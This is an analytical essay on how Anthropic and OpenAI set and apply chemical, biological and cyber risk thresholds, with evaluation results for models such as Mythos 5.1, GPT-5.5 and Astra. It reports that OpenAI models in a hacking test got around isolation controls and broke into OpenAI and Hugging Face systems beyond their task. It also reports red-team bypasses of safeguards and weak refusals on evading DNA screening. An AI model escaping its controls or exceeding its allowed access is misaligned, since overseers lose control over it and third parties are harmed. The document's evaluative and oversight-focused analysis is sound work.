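Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards mainly to stop people with modest training from making known weapons. Its other threshold in this area, CB-2, concerns attackers who already have money and trained scientists and want to make weapons that nobody has made before. A novice may need a model to explain why a routine procedure failed, while a funded team can work that out for itself but may have nobody who can design a new agent. Few people in the world have that skill, so few are qualified to judge whether a model has it.

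Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, after acknowledging that many models already met the old wording taken literally. Claude Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, judging by what the company wrote about the model soon afterwards, but Anthropic concluded that it fell short of the new one.

### From safety levels to a strong argument

The rewording followed a much larger revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024, but until version 3.0 it still had to apply a defined set of safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. It now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make once a model crosses a threshold. For CB-2, this is a "strong argument" that using or stealing the model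 will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

That is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it unilaterally. For CB-2, it makes the more modest promise to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. Its industry recommendation and its own commitment differ most on protection against theft. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need something like Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND for keeping out state-level attackers, but it commits only to matching or exceeding its existing ASL-3 protections.

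Anthropic used biology to explain why the old approach had failed. Its quick tests could no longer rule out danger, and a long laboratory trial it supported had not settled the question. Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold crossing to persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that it could not make a convincing public case while it was unsure itself. It also argued that one company might be unable to build some safeguards for more capable models, and that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

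Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a GovAI post giving their own views, that their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They became more positive on a closer reading because the new Risk Reports and published safety goals disclose more than before, and because they would rather Anthropic admitted its constraints than retained a promise it would not honour. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

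They also relay an argument, relevant to CB-2, that Anthropic should now find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, a crossing at the higher thresholds would have brought very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare one. Version 3.0 made the consequences of a crossing much less burdensome.

For now, Anthropic itself decides whether an argument is strong. It concedes that developers may disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

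### Three wordings in fourteen months

Version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, contained a predecessor to CB-2. That threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", and applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold; Williams and Freund say it gave no reason for doing so. Anthropic also created separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as expert-backed teams.

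This wording is too broad because many things significantly help experts. A good catalogue of inks would significantly help professional banknote forgers, but a machine that could replace their only engraver would be far more dangerous. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met the threshold if it was read literally, but said this reading missed the risk it had meant to describe.

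Anthropic changed the text in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's changelog. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

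Anthropic defined the threshold's terms mostly in footnotes. The team might be "a program with millions of dollars available", supported by recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The small number of specialists could be, for example, "hundreds". "Otherwise" means "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The weapon must be capable of consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

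A biologist could assess a model against this text much more easily than against "significantly help", because it describes the user, the person whom the model would replace and the year to compare against. But it is also narrower. If a model let a team that already employs a world-leading specialist test ten times as many designs in a year, it would significantly help the team without replacing anyone. Such a model would have met the old threshold without clearly meeting the new one.

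The new text also assumes that scarce expertise is the primary barrier. RAND's Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute a related claim in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as an obstacle. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. That example involves a known product, so it bears more directly on CB-1 than on the design of something new. But if they are right about expertise more generally, a model could make a novel weapon more likely by removing some other obstacle, without meeting a threshold defined by the replacement of specialists.

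### The ruling on Claude Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5 was the first difficult case under the new wording. Anthropic concluded that it did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic published fuller evidence for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version.

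According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the help saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides rare insights that few experts could. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

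The top of this scale corresponds closely to CB-2, so Anthropic has a measure that could in principle show that a model had crossed the threshold. But it doesn't specify how many experts would have to award a 4, or in which fields. The chemists' ratings also show how much the result depends on which experts are chosen. There were only three raters, and their scores were so far apart that a different third chemist could have led to a very different result.

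A tabletop exercise came closest to testing whether a model can replace a specialist. Frontier Design Group, which ran it with Anthropic, gave five biologists with doctorates 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists, and each worked with an expert in using language models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

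This result doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, though it looks like evidence that the model can stand in for a specialist. There are far more plant pathologists with doctorates than the few hundred people Anthropic has in mind, and a written plan leaves out most of the work. Five teams are also too few to show that specialists keep an edge. If specialists had no advantage, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so no ranking of the teams could have met the usual one-in-twenty standard.

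Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design a novel or enhanced agent with the model's help. The model contributed a good deal to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. This is more direct evidence against the model having crossed the threshold than the tabletop exercise is for it, because the fellows' task was much closer to the one the threshold describes.

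Mythos 5.1 did best on tests that a computer can score. One came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which has given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. They receive measurements for a set of RNA sequences without being told what was measured, then predict the values for other sequences and design new ones that should score higher. On average, the model beat at least nine-tenths of these people on prediction and at least three-quarters on design. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted better than the best human had. In another test, it outperformed a simple application of a specialised protein model at predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Anthropic calls both tests early indicators of abilities that are "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biology. Low scores could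 have ruled out that capability, but the model scored too high for the tests to do so.

The ruling therefore rested on four weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted a user's poor framing and glossed over obstacles until somebody challenged it. It sometimes misreported what papers had concluded. It also presented guesses as reliable figures, or wrote plans that ignored the limits it had been given. Anthropic thought that better prompting and software could reduce some of these faults, but not the lack of ideas and knowledge.

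Those are sensible reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist. But CB-2 requires success from start to finish, so one serious weakness is enough to rule that a model falls short. Ruling that it has crossed the threshold would require evidence about every stage, and nobody could ethically gather that evidence by making and releasing a weapon. The wording therefore makes "not crossed" much easier to support, even for people acting in good faith.

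Most participants used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. As an important caveat, Anthropic says it suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the final one. The biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz assumes that Mythos 5.1 is nonetheless strictly more capable. If he is right, Anthropic was judging a model somewhat closer to the threshold than Mythos 5, which it had already found hard to judge.

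Outside reviewers who assessed the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they had reservations about how Anthropic reached that ruling. They estimated that the ruling may have rested on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. They also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because the people had up to three hours while the model had a computing allowance worth about $50 at public prices, far less than the cost of a specialist's time. Anthropic's own results give this some support. When Anthropic allowed the model 24 hours, twice as much text and the reports of earlier attempts, it improved on every measure, although those reports may explain part of the gain. A higher score would not have changed the ruling, because Anthropic already regards the test as insufficient.

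The reviewers' more serious objection was that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although METR had tested it for autonomy. Outsiders had supplied parts of the evidence, with Dyno Therapeutics grading the RNA results and Frontier Design Group helping to run the tabletop exercise. But the reviewers wanted someone outside the company to judge the evidence as a whole. SecureBio had already reviewed a recent Anthropic Risk Report, and the reviewers recommended similar reviews for every major model, in which the assessor sees the unpublished data, asks the company follow-up questions and publishes its conclusions.

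### A correction or a moved line

There is a good case that Anthropic was simply correcting a badly written threshold, because one that almost any useful research assistant meets doesn't identify a special danger. Anthropic disclosed the problem in April, before it changed the text. When it released Mythos 5, it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it again acknowledged that its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Readers can use these disclosures to work out how the models would have fared under the old wording, and a company trying to evade the threshold would not have made them.

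The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic made the change after it knew that models met the old text, two days before it released Claude Opus 4.8 and within weeks of releasing Mythos 5. The change spared the company from declaring that the threshold had been crossed. The new text mentions stages such as formulation and dissemination, which suggests advice from people who know how weapons programmes work, but the changelog doesn't name any specialist who proposed or checked it. The public therefore can't tell whether biologists corrected the executives' wording or the executives chose wording that kept their models below the threshold.

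Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks at nothing else. He objects more strongly to revising thresholds under pressure. He would let companies relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a pending release prompts the change, and thinks they should sometimes honour a threshold even after deciding it was a mistake. Otherwise, people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why crossing a threshold doesn't count. He no longer takes the companies' thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't.

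The August report also gives estimates relevant to the new wording. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated that each threat actor had a 1 to 10 per cent chance of attempting a weapon of this kind, that each attempt had a 1 to 10 per cent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and that a successful weapon had a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being used over a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Estimates of the overall risk ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such actors.

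Mowshowitz thinks these chances are too low, partly because actors who expected to succeed would try more often. That objection also applies to CB-2. If a model raised a skilled team's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, it would double the danger in this calculation, even without replacing a single specialist. The danger would rise further if the better odds led others to try. Anthropic's threshold no longer covers "significant help" of that sort, although it would raise the risk in Anthropic's own calculation. According to a news story about the report on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty.

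Anthropic was more cautious in practice than in its ruling. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its weaker models have, restricting some research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also placed above CB-1 and below CB-2, kept the narrower protections of Opus 4.8.

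In practice, Anthropic widens its safeguards at a threshold somewhere between CB-1 and CB-2 that its policy doesn't define. Anthropic could write this threshold down and tie it to measurable criteria, such as how often an expert has to correct a generalist team that uses the model. Outsiders could then check the decision to widen safeguards, which is the one that changes what users can do.

Wider safeguards also make up for a doubtful ruling only if they work. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review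 of the August report but had not.

On balance, the old wording did need correcting, but Anthropic should first have declared the old threshold crossed, then explained why the crossing meant less than it seemed to, and only then proposed a better threshold. Under version 3.0, this would have required few extra safeguards. The main drawback would have been embarrassment, because the policy requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets the industry standard for any threshold it has crossed. For CB-2, that standard probably includes protection against theft by states, which Mowshowitz notes Anthropic still does not attempt to provide.

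### OpenAI's Critical level and SecureBio's access

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's CB-2 is the Critical level for biology and chemistry in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model that helped a world-leading specialist create a novel threat could therefore be Critical at OpenAI but fall short of CB-2, because it would not have replaced the specialist. Anthropic's threshold has no separate provision for a model that works alone in a laboratory.

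OpenAI did not place GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, at the Critical level in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another scored new methods in computational biology separately for accuracy and novelty. To test autonomy, the company Sequitur Research had the model run several weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, with no human steering during the run. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for a worrying result in this simulation, so the test could not settle whether the model had reached the Critical level.

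OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards, working in a secure setting. OpenAI published only their overall conclusion, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Anthropic's reviewers had found much the same weakness in Mythos 5.1, and agreement between separate groups testing different companies' models makes the finding more credible. But the two experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, whereas the Critical level concerns what the model can do for an expert. An expert who supplied the initial idea and pressed the model on the details might get further.

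SecureBio tested the same model for OpenAI. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio could test the model with all safeguards, with the separate biological filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

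It found no distinct jump in biological ability. The model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and did about as well on a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. It scored lower than before on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. It did well at reproducing published biological AI tools, sometimes surpassing the published results. These mixed results give no sign that the model moved suddenly closer to the Critical level, but they can't show how close earlier models already were.

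SecureBio's more consequential finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its separate filters off, refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. When SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. When switched on, the filters had blocked every request throughout, but the model's own refusals still matter because somebody might get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. SecureBio could demonstrate the fault and the repair by running the same test twice, but nobody has yet agreed on a test that would show a ruling on novel weapons to be wrong.

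## Cyber attacks: two similar models and only one company with a threshold

A testable threshold should be easier to write for cyber attacks than for biology, because researchers can build a computer network, let a model attack it and see whether it gets in, whereas nobody could ethically test a novel biological weapon from start to finish. Yet when Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model in April 2026 that could take over the same simulated company network, only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers, while Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

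### How the companies word the danger

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", meaning software flaws that real attackers could use. A model reaches the Critical level if it can defeat well-defended systems without human help.

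Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, a model crosses the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. To apply this threshold, the company has to estimate how criminals would behave as well as what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. One example might be a model that finds and exploits flaws by itself but costs more to run than a criminal would pay a human hacker.

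Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), researchers at a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise both kinds of wording in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They find the same vague qualifiers and unclear baselines as in the biological thresholds, and object that companies do not make clear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. They also think the companies worry too much about novel attacks and too little about common ones becoming cheaper.

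Some companies have tried to be more exact. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold drop in what an expert attacker must spend to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. It later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues say the reason is unknown. These figures all measure an attacker's spending, time or productivity, which a security practitioner could estimate and dispute.

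### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic never wrote a threshold for cyber attacks. When it rewrote its policy in October 2024, it said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to a forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In 2025 it still thought that a model able to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but said it was not yet clear where to set the threshold or what safeguards to require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer covers the subject.

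The new policy doesn't explain the omission. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic had come to think cyber attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk gives this some support, since its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic also says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Cyber attacks fit more easily under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts economic damage as well as deaths and injuries.

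Whatever the reason, the timing was unfortunate, because version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use. Anthropic had presumably settled the policy before it knew how good the model was at hacking. But it has revised the policy several times since, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a cybersecurity blog, notes that there was still no cyber threshold in August. The commentary nevertheless calls offensive cyber "the single heaviest driver of change" in Anthropic's Risk Report that month.

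Anterola and colleagues object that Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities but hasn't committed to act on the results. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development even if its policy doesn't require it to, but this leaves the choice entirely to the company. Anthropic describes tiers of cyber risk in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. Jackson and colleagues note that the framework doesn't explicitly link those tiers to thresholds.

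### The same network, attacked by both models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built the simulated network and named it "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 linked steps, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network has flaws common in real companies, such as outdated software, badly configured machines and reused passwords. In a completed run, the model carries out all 32 steps without human help.

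AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives AISI's first results for GPT-5.5. AISI published further results for both models in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
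|---|---|---|
| Success rate on AISI's expert-level single tasks | 73% | 67% |
| Runs completed, April results | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Runs completed, May results | 6 of 10, with a newer version | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview did better each time, but ten runs are too few to show that it was the better attacker. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 40 per cent of the time in April's test and a quarter of the time in May's. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which simulates industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never done so. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change a good deal between versions with the same name, so a ruling on one version may not hold for the next.

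AISI left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already entered. But both models were still improving when they reached AISI's limit on the amount of text they could process, so an attacker who let them process more text might do better.

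The result doesn't show whether either model could automate attacks on the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition of High, because AISI's network wasn't hardened. OpenAI had better evidence for the other part of the definition. In its own tests on widely used software, GPT-5.5 ran research campaigns lasting several days and found credible flaws, but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI treated these results as important evidence that the model had reached High, and as evidence that it had not reached Critical.

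### A guarded release and a restricted one

To provide the safeguards that a High rating requires, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests and used two automated filters, one to identify conversations about cybersecurity and one to block dangerous answers. It could also suspend suspicious accounts. Security professionals who proved their identity could apply for "Trusted Access", which lets them look for flaws and analyse malicious software with fewer refusals but still blocks activities such as stealing passwords. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported that the model was being released to subscribers on several plans and that software developers would get access later.

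AISI also tested these safeguards. Its red teamers took six hours to find a single method that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious attempts that other outside red teamers had made.

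Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored these partners but did not block their requests, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In a footnote to its safety report, Anthropic states that the decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

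Restricting access had its own weaknesses. According to the same commentary on the August Risk Report, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April and could access several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The commentary's author also doubts that keeping the later Mythos 5 invitation-only achieves much, believing that equally capable models are freely available.

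### How much the threshold decided

Expert judgement seems to have led to more caution than a threshold did. Mythos Preview would almost certainly have been rated High under OpenAI's framework, which allows the general release of a High model if its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic was more cautious than that, though no rule required it to be.

But the models may have differed more than AISI's results suggest. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 could not produce a working exploit of the most serious kind against any of the hardened software it tried. If both reports are right, Anthropic had the more dangerous model and some reason to treat it differently. However, the companies used different software and test conditions, so their reports don't show how large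 the gap was.

OpenAI's threshold also explains less of its decision than it seems to, and models with the same High rating have reached the public on quite different terms. The company had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking High, so giving GPT-5.5 that rating changed nothing. OpenAI placed new restrictions on GPT-5.5, mainly on searching for flaws on a large scale and combining them into longer attacks, because it judged the model more capable than other High models. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) rated an Instant model High for the first time. OpenAI later rated its GPT-5.6 models High too, but began with a limited preview for a small group of partners, which it said at the time was at the American government's request.

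The threshold probably had more influence before April than during it. OpenAI had been building its cyber safeguards over several models, while Anthropic was still developing the ones it wanted for a general release. A threshold gives a company a reason to prepare before it has a dangerous model, and it lets outsiders check whether the company has kept its commitments. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, it would have broken no commitment on cyber attacks, and its critics could have objected only to its judgement.

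### What security contests measure

Most early tests of models' hacking abilities came from capture-the-flag contests, in which security enthusiasts break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These challenges are convenient tests because a computer can check the answer. OpenAI uses challenges from public contests, and its in-house cybersecurity expert judges whether each one requires school, university or professional skill. The challenges are now too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic took from Cybench, a public collection, on each of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 scored at or near the maximum on OpenAI's professional set.

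AISI's own single tasks are also almost too easy to measure progress. AISI ranks them by how long a human expert would need, but only six would take eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of those. AISI can still measure progress only because it limits how much text a model may process on each task.

Even a harder contest would leave out most of what determines the damage. The people who write the challenges know how to break software, but the harm a model does also depends on what an attack costs and how quickly defenders respond. Judging those takes people who investigate crime or protect networks. AISI's April results show why this expertise is needed. An attacker whose model succeeds in one run in ten needs 22 runs for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while an attacker whose model succeeds in three runs in ten needs only seven. If nobody is watching, the only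 difference is that the weaker model costs about three times as much to use. If defenders notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success with the weaker model and a 30 per cent chance with the stronger one.

Test designers have to choose which of these situations to imitate. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and it passed 14 of 15 scenarios. Under this rule, a model with only a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario more than half the time. The rule is sensible for a patient attacker whom nobody notices, but it overstates the danger to a closely monitored network. In a separate test on web applications, OpenAI scored consistency across attempts, partly because defenders can detect an attacker who tries many times.

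Defenders' speed matters in the same way. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in version 148. The model could still exploit other flaws when Anthropic removed those two, so its skill was real. But the danger to the public would depend on how many people had installed the update, which the test didn't measure.

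### What security specialists make of the tests

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found the tests informative. It concluded that GPT-5.5 gives significant help to novice and moderately skilled attackers, and sometimes has specialised knowledge that most experts lack. Irregular also measured cost, which contests usually ignore, and found that the average cost of each success on its longer scenarios was 2.7 times lower than with GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 54 per cent of attempts at evading detection, compared with over 90 per cent at attacking networks and exploiting flaws. Irregular thought that weaknesses in operational security, or staying hidden, would limit the model's use in real attacks.

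Anterola and colleagues call AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview the best public proxy for the abilities that the companies' thresholds describe, though not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. Airbus Protect (2026), a security firm, goes further and describes it as the first evaluation to test the model rigorously against real-world cyber capabilities. That description is too generous because the test network had no defenders.

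Jackson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that harder tests are the right response. In early 2025, around when models first completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent in a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. Serious harm thus began while models were still poor at tests that experts find difficult, so a threshold based on those tests could miss a large increase in ordinary crime.

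Expert judgments and automated tests can also point to different conclusions about the same model. The American government's AI institute found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier OpenAI models on contest challenges and at finding flaws. When its specialists questioned the model, they saw only a marginal improvement on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had its own panel of outside security advisers. It says they advised on which defensive work the safeguards should allow, and it doesn't credit them with any part in the High rating.

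*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders to the simulated networks to watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Its researchers found that their AI attacker could take over every professional and military-grade training network they tried, some with more than 20 machines, and concluded that networks without active defenders are no longer a challenge for the best models. AISI also plans networks with monitoring and real-time responses. These tests would take defenders' speed into account, but a model's score would then depend on how good the defenders were. If the defenders improved along with the attackers, a more dangerous model might score no higher than the last one, so a company would need to keep the defenders fixed before it could use the score to set a threshold.

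## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical threshold for cyber attacks

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ruled that the model had not reached Critical, the higher of its two levels for cyber attacks. By September it had ruled that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI had not yet specified any safeguards for that level.

### Two conditions without numbers

A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without help, flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't yet know about and turn them into working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

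Both conditions leave a lot to judgement. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. A "hardened" system has extra protections, but every popular browser has some, and OpenAI didn't specify how many are enough. Its two examples of "novel" attacks are those that use unknown flaws and those that control captured machines in new ways, but it's unclear whether a new combination of old techniques would count.

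In 2025 the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said Critical sounded "extremely high". Its author worried that models might greatly help human hackers before being able to automate an attack.

Most of this criticism has held up. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber attacks in February 2026, and by the summer the same rating covered models of very different strength. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that a second, unreleased OpenAI model also played a key role. A model could therefore help break into another company without being rated Critical. But the Critical threshold was closer than "extremely high" suggests, since OpenAI went from its first High rating to its first possible Critical one in about six months.

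### From a warning to a release in four weeks

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal OpenAI hacking test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do.

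OpenAI was testing Astra at about the same time, though Astra was not involved. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day, citing its test results and "expert assessments" by people it didn't name. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place.

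OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra. It had also introduced a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The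 company also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework and to involve outside organisations.

On 1 September OpenAI said in one announcement that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to say exactly when Astra would be broadly available. OpenAI released it two days later. The company also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November.

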